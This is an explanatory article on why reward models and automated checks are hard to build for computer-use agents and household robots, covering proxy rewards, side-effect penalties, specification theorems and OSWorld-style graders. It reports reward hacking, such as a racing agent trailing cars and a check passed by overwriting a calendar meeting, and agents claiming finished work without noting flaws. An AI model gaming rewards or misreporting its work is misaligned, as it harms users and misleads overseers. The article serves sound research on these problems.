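# Why it is hard to design reward models for general computer use and real-world robots

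## What a reward is, and where ready-made ones come from

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In chess or Go, the rules of the game determine the reward. Most of what people want from a computer assistant or a household robot has no built-in scoring rules, so engineers have to create a way to score it. Often they build a reward model, a second AI system that scores the work of the first. Nobody yet knows how to build a reward model accurate enough to train a machine for work as open-ended as using a computer or tidying a kitchen.

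A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes a command line. A user might ask it to "book the cheapest refundable flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June and put it in my calendar". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* lists planning and booking travel among the product's everyday uses. Someone might also ask a kitchen robot with an arm and a camera to "clear the table and put the cups in the dishwasher".

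### The vocabulary

The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. Even a robot's motors and joints belong to the environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot set their positions at will. The computation of the reward is also part of the environment, because an agent that could set its own reward could get a high one without doing the task.

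At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screenshot or a camera image, and takes an action, such as a click, a keystroke or a motor command. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the policy over the whole history of observations and actions. The agent needs that history in the flight request, for example, because the current screenshot does not show which airlines it has already checked. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order.

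A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what the agent did or brought about. Training tries to raise the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here t is the current step, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives fifty steps from now adds 0.99⁴⁹, or about 0.61, to the return. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

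Many training algorithms compare the return of each attempt with an average, then make the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely and the actions in worse ones less likely. If every attempt scores zero, the average is also zero, and the policy does not change.

*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, describes the typical reward for computer tasks as +1 when the task is complete and 0 at every step before that, over trajectories of 50 to 200 steps. This is an outcome reward. It depends only on whether the agent reached the goal, so the algorithm has to work out which steps deserve credit. A process reward scores how well the agent carried out the steps.

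More frequent rewards can greatly speed up learning. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2 on a hand-weighted mix of signals from the game. When the researchers rewarded only wins and penalised only losses, training ran about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. But designers can get each extra signal wrong. Sony's agent for the racing game Gran Turismo earned reward for its progress around the track, and if the car ahead was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision. Sony's researchers had to add a reward for overtaking. These signals measure the state of a game rather than the quality of a single move, so at most they resemble process rewards. They involve the same tradeoff, though, because they speed up learning but require the designer to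 make more guesses about what good play looks like.

A verifier is any program or model that decides whether a finished attempt fulfilled its task. Ten lines of code may be enough. A reward model is a trained or prompted model that supplies the reward when no exact rule is available. Leike and colleagues proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then using it to train the agent, which separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Their proposal relies partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

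A proxy reward is the reward actually computed, by any method, as opposed to what the designer or user wants. Where the two differ, an agent can earn a high proxy reward without doing what the designer or user wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### The screen is not the state

The agent cannot observe the full state of the world, and usually the verifier cannot either. In Hu and colleagues' formal model, the state of a computer includes the memory of running programs, the files, the databases and the condition of the network. The agent receives only a screenshot, perhaps with a text list of the page's elements. Researchers call this partial observability. The reward in the model depends on the state. According to the survey, when nobody can inspect the state, a proxy based on observations has to stand in for it.

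If two different states produce the same image, a verifier that receives only the image must give them the same score. A calendar window can show the Boston flight on 3 June whether or not the entry has reached the server that the user's phone reads from. A camera pointed at a closed dishwasher takes the same picture whether there are four cups inside or none. Giving the verifier the whole trajectory helps, since an earlier frame may show the cups going in, but the verifier still lacks any information that no frame recorded. When a verifier passes a failed attempt, this is called a false positive.

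### Why Go, mathematics and code are easy to score

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its Go program AlphaGo with a simple reward: 0 during play, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Even this reward required people to choose rules for scoring the game. Mathewson points out that the final position of a Go game does not by itself settle who won, and that computer Go relies on the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a computable score for any game. Other rule sets produce the same result except in rare cases. People did this small piece of engineering once, and the reward then worked for every game.

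Mathematics problems and programming exercises work in much the same way. Once somebody has written an answer key, a program can mark any number of answers by comparison. Unit tests, which are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, do the same for programming exercises. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes this preparation as research that people do in advance to make later checking easy. The reward is nearly exact, but an answer key also passes a right answer that came from wrong reasoning, and a set of tests passes faulty code if none of the inputs triggers the fault. Wei therefore asks for tests with "ample coverage".

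Wei lists five things that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's results closely match the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave a shorter list in a post quoted by Willison (2025). The environment must be resettable, so a new attempt can start; efficient, so many attempts can be made; and rewardable, meaning an automated process can score each attempt.

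Go, an answer key and a unit test share the four properties that matter most for the two requests above. Each operates in a closed world, where nothing outside the board, the page or the test machine can alter the result. A program can read every stone or returned value directly, without having to infer it from a picture. Resetting takes almost no effort. Each also has one agreed criterion of success, which somebody has already written down.

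Wei goes further and proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and AI has solved most of them. This evidence is skewed because, as Wei notes, benchmarks that are hard to check are unlikely to become popular. Still, the law fits the field's recent history. In a review of 2025 excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy described reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, on tasks such as mathematics and code puzzles, as that year's major new stage in training language models.

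### Universe and World of Bits

Long before that, OpenAI tried to extend the recipe from games to computers in general with *Universe* (2016), a platform on which an agent could operate any program as a person does, from the pixels on the screen and with a virtual keyboard and mouse. A remote-desktop connection made this possible without access to the program's internals. Although the interface was fully general, Universe had no equally general source of rewards.

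The first release included 1,000 games written for Flash, a browser technology of the time, but only 100 of them had reward functions. Researchers could read success in older Atari games directly from the program's memory, but Flash games stored that information in too many different ways. Many did show a score on the screen. Standard text-recognition software failed on the odd fonts and moving backgrounds, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the digits and pass them to the agent as reward. This network was already a learned model that produced a reward from pixels, but its job was easy because each game's programmers had already decided what deserved points. When OpenAI asked the public for more software, it asked for programs that had well-defined objectives or showed a number on the screen that could serve as reward, and a word processor has no such number.

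For the web, OpenAI built 80 miniature tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a contact in a simulated email client. It had also begun building tasks on realistic sites. In one, which is close to the first request above, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it through a website's interface. The team used cached recordings of the sites, partly to avoid "booking lots of real flights".

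*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) turned the caching into a method for building web tasks. The two main challenges it named were finding a large and varied set of tasks and giving each a well-defined reward that would stay reproducible while the web changed. Crowdworkers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites, and the researchers stored the web traffic to create an offline approximation of each site. The stored site provided a closed world and an easy reset, since every attempt started from the same place, and the demonstrated answer provided an agreed criterion for success. However, the method limited tasks to questions with known answers, on sites frozen on the day of the recording.

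Even when web tasks had rewards, agents struggled to learn them. A Universe agent learned the video game Pong in an hour and reached a score of +17 out of 21, at a speed where human players managed only −11. But on some of the browser tasks, reinforcement learning rarely found a success, so OpenAI used behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the action a demonstrator took in each situation. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) explained in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* that one mistake can ruin the whole sequence in a task like booking a flight, and that an agent that never finds a successful sequence stops learning. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row, a policy that picks the right action 90% of the time succeeds in about 35% of attempts, while an untrained policy that picks it 10% of the time earns a reward in only one attempt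 in ten billion.

Karpathy later came to think the project was far too early for this reason. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Patel that an agent pressing keys at random gets too little reward to learn from, and that developers now train computer-use agents on top of a large language model, which already encodes some information about what a web page is for. OpenAI took this approach when it returned to the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, was codenamed "World of Bits 2", and that one developer estimated that training compute had increased about 100,000 times. Better starting policies and more compute made the reward much easier to reach, but they did not supply the reward itself. Edward Sun, another of the developers, said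 the method works "as long as you can grade the task".

### The two requests against the list

The flight request depends on events the agent doesn't control. Fares change while it searches, other people buy seats, and sites go down. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview with the developers, Casey Chu called such breakdowns a major limitation of training on real websites.

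A program can read only part of the relevant state. It can open the user's calendar and look for the entry, but it normally can't open the airline's reservation system, so it has to rely on a confirmation page or an email. Checking that the fare was the cheapest is harder, because no single page shows this. The assumption that judging is easier than doing helps little here, since a verifier would have to search the fares again at about the same time, which is most of the original task.

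Resetting the real site is also expensive, since a purchase costs money and may not be reversible. Engineers can build a copy of the booking site that can be reset and whose database a program can read, but then they are training on an invented airline with invented fares. A copy also hides some of the harm an agent can do. Isa Fulford, of the same OpenAI team, imagined an agent that is asked to buy one thing and buys a hundred options to make sure the user is satisfied. The extra purchases are side effects, meaning changes the agent causes that were neither requested nor needed for the task. A verifier that checks only for the right item would pass the attempt.

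The kitchen is worse on almost every count. There is no database of cups to query, only cameras and the robot's other sensors, and a cup behind a jug won't appear in the image. Someone may put down another glass during an attempt. After each attempt, a person or another machine has to lay the table again in real time and may have to replace broken items. Wei attributes AI's slower progress in the physical world to this difference in the speed of iteration.

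Both requests sound clear until somebody has to write the test, because neither comes with an agreed criterion for success. It is unclear whether a fare that refunds in vouchers counts as refundable, or whether the person who wants the table cleared wants the vase left on it.

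## Why an instruction does not fix a reward

Even if a program could observe everything relevant, including the airline's database and every cup in the kitchen, someone would still have to decide how much reward each outcome deserves. The user's instruction determines only part of this. Researchers call the task of deciding the rest the specification problem.

### What the two requests leave open

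In the flight example, suppose the agent finds two refundable fares for 3 June: $210 for a nonstop flight, and $140 for one whose two connections add eight hours. The cheaper flight fits the literal request better, but many people would prefer the nonstop. If no refundable fare is left that day, the user might accept 2 June or a flight to Providence, or might want the agent to buy nothing. The browser may hold three saved cards, one of them the employer's, and the user hasn't said which to use. The user also hasn't listed what the agent must leave alone, such as the noon meeting already in the calendar, the frequent-flyer points, or the ticked box that agrees to marketing emails.

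The kitchen request has the same gaps. One cup is hand-painted and the dishwasher would ruin it, another is half full because somebody is still drinking from it, and the dishwasher may already contain clean plates. "Clear the table" also doesn't specify where to put the post.

A longer instruction helps, but nobody can make it complete. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the problem to writing contracts between people, and argues that a foolproof specification might have to spell out an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours. If a kitchen holds just twenty objects that a robot could either disturb or leave alone, there are 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million.

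### Side effects and a penalty for them

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the standard account of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They imagined a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but the robot could also damage the walls or the electrical sockets. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives everything else no value, so the agent may do serious damage for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

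That suggests the shortcut of penalising change in general. The crudest version penalises distance from the starting state, which gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing things too. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. With some penalties of this kind, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer could eat it, because eating it would have been an irreversible change.

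Their alternative compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on its last step. The agent receives the task reward minus β·d, where β sets the strength of the penalty and d is the relative reachability measure:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the do-nothing state, and x runs over all |S| possible states. R(s; x) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The formula therefore averages how much less reachable the action has made each state. For example, a room might contain two vases that the agent can break but not mend, while it can undo everything else. Breaking one vase puts half of all states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both raises the penalty to 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to s′, gives the maximum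 penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. To catch delayed damage, the full method also simulates what would happen afterwards if the agent stopped acting.

In one small grid world, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, from which the agent could never retrieve it. The agent with no penalty and the agent with the simpler measure both took that route. The agent with relative reachability took a longer route.

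The exact calculation requires the reachability between all pairs of states, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged is intractable for anything more complex than a grid world. Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. An agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

A deeper weakness is that the size of a change is a poor guide to its harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. This penalty favors releasing a small amount of toxic waste over a larger amount of oxygen. Changing β does not help, because a high value shuts down the plant and a low one risks releasing the toxic waste. Booking the flight raises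 the same problem. Paying for the ticket is a large and possibly irreversible change that the user asked for, while sending a passport number to a dubious reseller barely alters which states the agent can reach. Giving each kind of change its own weight brings back the original specification problem, because the designer has to choose those weights.

### What happens to the things a designer omits

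Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out how much harm an omission can cause. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the human always prefers more of each. Limited resources rule out some combinations, and increasing any attribute uses up some of those resources. The robot maximises a proxy that rises with some attributes and leaves out at least one. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the human's utility, the proxy and the resource constraint are all continuous functions.

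Their main theorem also requires that, for every utility level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute can produce this. Under that condition, for any such proxy, any omitted attribute and any utility level, however low, optimising the proxy eventually brings the human's utility down to that level or below if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough. If the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for at least one proxy.

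Their example is a system that recommends online content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is their sum, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure, and the system starts with low values for both:

| State (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Proxy | True utility |
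|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the designers' utility rise together. Utility peaks in the second row, but the optimiser continues past that point because the proxy is still rising. The loss stops at zero in this example because negative values would free no further resources. In the theorem, lowering an omitted attribute always frees resources, so the loss continues until the attribute reaches its lower bound.

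An agent that can only choose from the flights on sale is fairly safe from this result, because even the worst ticket does limited harm. The danger grows as the agent gets more ways to lower the fare. It might open a credit card for the sign-up discount, or claim a student rate for someone who isn't a student.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that outcomes improve if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, or, for a robot that wastes no resources, if the human revises the proxy often enough. The first remedy is the ideal version of a side-effect penalty and has the same problem, which is that someone must identify those attributes.

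Including everything the user cares about in a reward is not enough either, because the reward can still weigh those things wrongly. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examined when maximising a proxy does harm. Following one of Neth's suggestions, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. They looked at outcomes where no attribute can improve without another getting worse, and proved that if the human regards even one of these outcomes as very bad, some proxy that rewards all the right attributes has that outcome as its maximum. The two fares are a mild example of wrong weights. The nonstop costs $70 more and saves eight hours, so an agent that values the user's time at $8 an hour buys the connecting flight and one that values it at $10 buys the nonstop,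 although both consider price and time. The theorem shows only that bad proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues left open how often training would produce one.

### Wishes that no step-by-step reward can express

Some tasks have no correct reward function of the usual kind. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on how the agent reached the current state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies and looks for a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies optimal. It proves that for some combinations of task and environment, none exists. The same is true when the task is a ranking of policies or of trajectories.

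Their simplest example is a grid in which the state is the agent's position and the task is "always move in the same direction". The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward makes all four optimal, every move is optimal in every square, so an agent that turns at every square earns just as much. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general reason, which is that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal.

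The same problem arises in office work when a user accepts either British or American dates in a spreadsheet, as long as the agent uses one style throughout. A reward can enforce this if it depends on the whole sheet, but not if it depends only on the cell the agent is filling in. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that enlarging the state in a simple way resolves a counterexample of this type. The theorem is therefore mostly a warning about how much information a reward must depend on. A reward model that scores one screenshot at a time cannot represent some reasonable wishes, however well it is trained.

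Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result is more of a problem for general agents, because a designer who wants one reward for every airline's website cannot assume that one exists.

### How specialists write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% reported designing their most recent reward function by trial and error. To study how this affects the rewards, the researchers used a small simulated world called Hungry Thirsty, a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The reward consists of four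 numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

They gave 30 people with research experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. 53% of the submitted rewards failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout of the grid the best policy under that reward was not the best policy for the task. Five people submitted rewards that failed even when food and water were in adjacent corners. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have avoided this, and the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added extra signals.

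The usual mistake was to rank the four conditions by how good each one seemed. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for thirst alone and 0.3 for hunger alone. Training adds rewards up over time, so under these numbers the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a related result for a simple model, in which even a slight reward for an intermediate goal can make the optimal policy stay at that goal and never go on to the real one.

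Trial and error also fits the reward to whatever algorithm the designer uses. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards with different discount rates and learning rates, and ranked them each time by how well the trained agents did at the actual task. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's success under one setting barely predicted its success under another. Of the 22 people in the study who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had passed over a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. These results come from one toy problem, but a reward for a kitchen task needs far more than four numbers, and nobody can check it by computing the best policy in every layout.

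### The written reward as evidence

If designers make such mistakes, an agent should perhaps not take their rewards literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, gathered in the settings the designer had in mind. Their assumption is that people tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those settings. The agent then works backwards:

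P(w | v, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of squares of grass the robot crosses. The designer wrote the weights v for the training environment M, and w is a guess at the weights the designer truly wants. P(w) is how plausible that guess was before v was known. The list φ contains the average feature totals the agent would get in M if it followed v, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true weights. β now stands for how competent the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, which stops a guess from looking likely merely because it scores every behaviour highly.

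In the running example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She forgets that the world may contain lava. Because the training map has none, the lava entry in φ is zero whatever reward she writes, and the weight on lava drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). The robot therefore stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. It then samples plausible weights and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across them, which takes it around the lava.

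Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on maps that were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. It also did well with 50 raw sensor readings and no lava label. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava as target.

In the flight example, suppose the designers tested only domestic connections. A cheap fare through Vancouver would involve crossing a border, which their reward carries no information about, so a cautious agent would avoid the fare or ask. It would also avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that the method also assumes the written reward is right for the training environment. That was not true for the five participants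 whose rewards failed in the easiest layouts of Hungry Thirsty.

The same idea can make rewards easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each environment, then combined these as independent evidence about one underlying reward. In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set rewards for five grid worlds, either one world at a time or all together. The second used a robot arm that had to move around a person and fragile objects. Across both experiments, writing the rewards separately took 51.4% less time. It also led to 69.8% less regret in environments the designers had not seen, where regret is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. In follow-up studies that varied the number and difficulty of the environments, the reductions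 were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The method helped most when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise did about as well as the usual one.

In the grid worlds, the researchers showed participants the desired path, so the experiment measured how well people turn a known goal into numbers. It did not test whether participants would have thought of the lava themselves. To address that gap, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training an agent on many partial objectives and testing it on others held back from training, though somebody still has to think of the held-back objectives.

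### How much common sense fills in

Much of this work predates language models that can interpret a request roughly as a colleague would. The obvious objection is that a capable agent already knows people dislike broken vases. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, raised this objection in the title of a 2024 talk, *Debunking the "dumb superintelligence" myth*, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites.

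In the flight example, a good language model can infer much of what the instruction leaves out, such as that the user wants one economy seat, that 3 June means the next one, and that the user doesn't want to open a new credit card to get a discount. Plenty of text describes what people generally want in these cases, but it doesn't show whether this user would pay $70 to save eight hours or whether the employer's card is acceptable for this trip. The agent can look for clues in past bookings or ask the user, but answering ten questions could take as much effort as booking the flight.

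What an instruction leaves out is also hard to interpret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared their method to the way a listener takes "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. That inference works only if the speaker had the alternative in mind. A user who doesn't mention connections may be happy with them or may not have thought about them, and the request would be worded the same either way.

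An agent's understanding of a request also does not determine what training rewards. Suppose the verifier checks only for a refundable ticket on the right date and a matching calendar entry. The agent then passes with any card, even if it can infer that it should not use the employer's. If the employer's card is the default, using it saves a few clicks, and with a discount factor below 1 the shorter attempt gets slightly more reward. Training would then push even an agent that can make this inference towards the wrong card. To prevent this, the reward has to cover such unstated requirements, for instance through a checklist that a language model writes for each task. But that model isn't given the card owner's identity either, and if its checklist contains the same wrong assumption that the agent made, the agent gets full reward.

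## Programs that check computer tasks

The most direct way to score work on a computer is to wait until the agent stops, then run a short program that reads the files, databases and settings the agent may have changed. The program can check things that a screenshot doesn't show. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, first released in April 2024, is the best-known collection of such checks. It contains 369 tasks in ordinary software, including Chrome and the LibreOffice office suite, each with its own check.

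### A check for the calendar entry

To check the calendar half of the flight request, a tester could build a copy of a booking site on which the cheapest refundable flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June leaves at 08:15. An OSWorld-style task then runs in five steps:

1. A script restores a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one, to a saved state. It copies in a calendar file that already contains the user's noon meeting on 3 June, and opens the browser and the calendar program.
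2. The agent receives the instruction and acts until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps.
3. The checking program fetches the calendar file from the virtual machine.
4. It compares the entries in the file with the expected result.
5. It returns a score.

The last two steps take a few lines of Python:

```python
def score(calendar):
    for event in calendar.events:
        if (event.date == "2027-06-03"
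                and event.start == "08:15"
                and "Boston" in event.title):
            return 1
    return 0
```

This check rejects some correct work. Suppose the agent books the right flight and adds an entry at 08:15 called "Flight SEA–BOS". Most travellers would be happy with that, but it scores 0 because the title doesn't contain the word "Boston".

It also passes some bad work. Suppose the agent opens the existing noon meeting, changes its title to "Flight to Boston" and moves its start to 08:15. The file now contains the expected entry and the score is 1, but the noon meeting is no longer in the user's calendar.

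The tester can fix both faults by accepting airport codes and comparing the rest of the calendar with the original file. In an illustrative spreadsheet task from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the grader similarly checks that the right cell holds the right total and that the other cells are unchanged. In the calendar task, however, the comparison would fail an agent that moved the meeting, which some users would want because they will be on a plane at noon.

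A task can also break during setup, before the agent starts. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task in which the agent must paste a picture at the cursor's position in a document. The setup script puts the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor is still loading, the cursor ends up in the wrong place.

### Live websites, private accounts and open-ended requests

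Some of OSWorld's original tasks used live websites, and many of those tasks stopped working as the sites changed. XLANG Lab found that the car rental site Budget.com had added a test to block automated visitors, and that speedtest.net had removed the export button one task depended on. Booking tasks also went out of date, so the team extended the booking windows from four months to eight or more.

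*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, avoids this by hosting its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. The environment can still change during an attempt, for example when the agent receives a new email that alters the task. But the designers decide these changes in advance, so the check can have a correct answer ready.

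Services that require a login are difficult for a different reason. The tester needs access to the account's data and a way to restore it. Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks use Google Drive, and they can fail during setup when the machine's network address changes. XLANG Lab officially allows testers to leave them out. Testing is easier when the tester owns the account. Artificial Analysis ran its office tasks in the real web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, kept the files in a real OneDrive folder, and had its grader read the saved files. A tester can do the same with a calendar account, but not with an airline's reservation system.

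A check also needs a list of acceptable results, and ordinary requests often have more of these than expected. One OSWorld task asked for a purple background without saying which shade. Another asked the agent to join two data tables without saying what to do with the second header row. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such gaps by rewriting OSWorld's instructions to spell out what the checking code required, while trying not to give away the solution. The success rate of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.2% to 73.1%. About a quarter of the GPT-5 agent's apparent failures therefore came from vague instructions.

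Designers can list several right answers or allow a margin of error. When the range of valid results is too wide for that, *OSWorld 2.0* tightens the instruction or drops the task. For qualities such as whether an email suits its context, it uses AI judges, which account for 11.53% of the total score. These choices make the scores more trustworthy but bias the benchmark towards work that a program can check. A request like "find me a nice hotel near the conference" would probably be made more specific or dropped.

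### Faults in the checks

Before releasing OSWorld, its creators spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checking. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users still sent about 300 pieces of feedback, which roughly ten people needed about two months to address. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". The repaired version, released in July 2025, is called OSWorld-Verified.

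Many of the grading faults it describes penalised correct work. One task asked for double spacing in a document's first two paragraphs, and the check accepted only one format for the empty line between them, though a user could reasonably format it either way. Other checks rejected spreadsheet formulas that were written differently from the expected ones but gave the same results. Annotators had also marked a request to customise the VS Code editor as impossible, but agents managed it by installing an extension.

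Wrongly passed attempts may still be common, because a company has much more reason to report a check that wrongly fails its agent than one that wrongly passes it. Most of the repairs also loosened the checks, for instance by ignoring small differences between images or accepting a range of colours. This lets more correct work pass, but each added tolerance can also let through some incorrect work.

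*OSWorld 2.0* tested its checks for both kinds of error. A coding agent wrote tests for each check, two people completed each task by hand, and several leading AI agents then attempted it. In one example, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a driving route would pass a check that reads only the stops along the way.

The checking programs still had faults. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must read emails, find the real approval letter among decoys and compile a checklist from ten files. The program makes a single comparison with a reference file, so any mistake gives a score of 0. On the public leaderboard, a leading model got 0 on this task while two weaker models got 1. In a meeting-scheduling task, a small difference in timing or formatting also reduced the score to 0, the same as for an agent that did nothing.

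The same team, at the data company Scale AI, also ran a test on Scale's own office tasks. Coding models had written 603 checks, and every one gave full marks to the reference answer. The team then changed the most important number in the finished documents for 38 tasks. None of the documents failed. Twenty-five kept a perfect score, and the other 13 lost between 0.4% and 10.7%.

In those 13 cases, a check did catch the wrong number, but the error had little effect on the average score. If a report is graded on 40 equally weighted items, one wrong figure lowers the score by only 2.5%, even when it is the figure the reader most needs. Training can then favour the worse answer. If a travel itinerary is graded on ten equally weighted items, one with the wrong date and everything else right scores 0.9, while one with the right date but no seat number or terminal scores 0.8. Shi and colleagues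 recommend giving a score of zero unless the crucial facts are right, and testing each new check on good answers that have been deliberately corrupted.

Scale sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that cheaply generated checks are inadequate. Its test also covered only one type of error in one company's tasks, though agents do make that type of error. When Artificial Analysis examined seven models' mistakes on its office tasks, misread values on the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. The agents' own reports could not replace a check either, because in 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

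### Checks written by AI models

A person may need hours to write one task with its starting files and its check, and reinforcement learning can use thousands of tasks. In May 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, presented a way to have AI models do this work. Their system splits it between two coding agents:

- The generator writes one script that creates the starting state and another that creates a correctly finished state, and runs them on two virtual machines.
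- The discriminator writes the check. It can read the task description and the contents of the two machines, but it has no access to the generator's scripts.

The separation exists because a single agent tends to write a check based on how it built the answer itself. In the flight example, an agent that had titled the calendar entry "AS 12 to Boston" might also have written a check that required exactly that title.

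The system accepts a task only if both scripts run without errors, the check gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished state, and a scan of the check's code finds no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points merely because a file exists. Otherwise, the agents revise their work, for up to five rounds.

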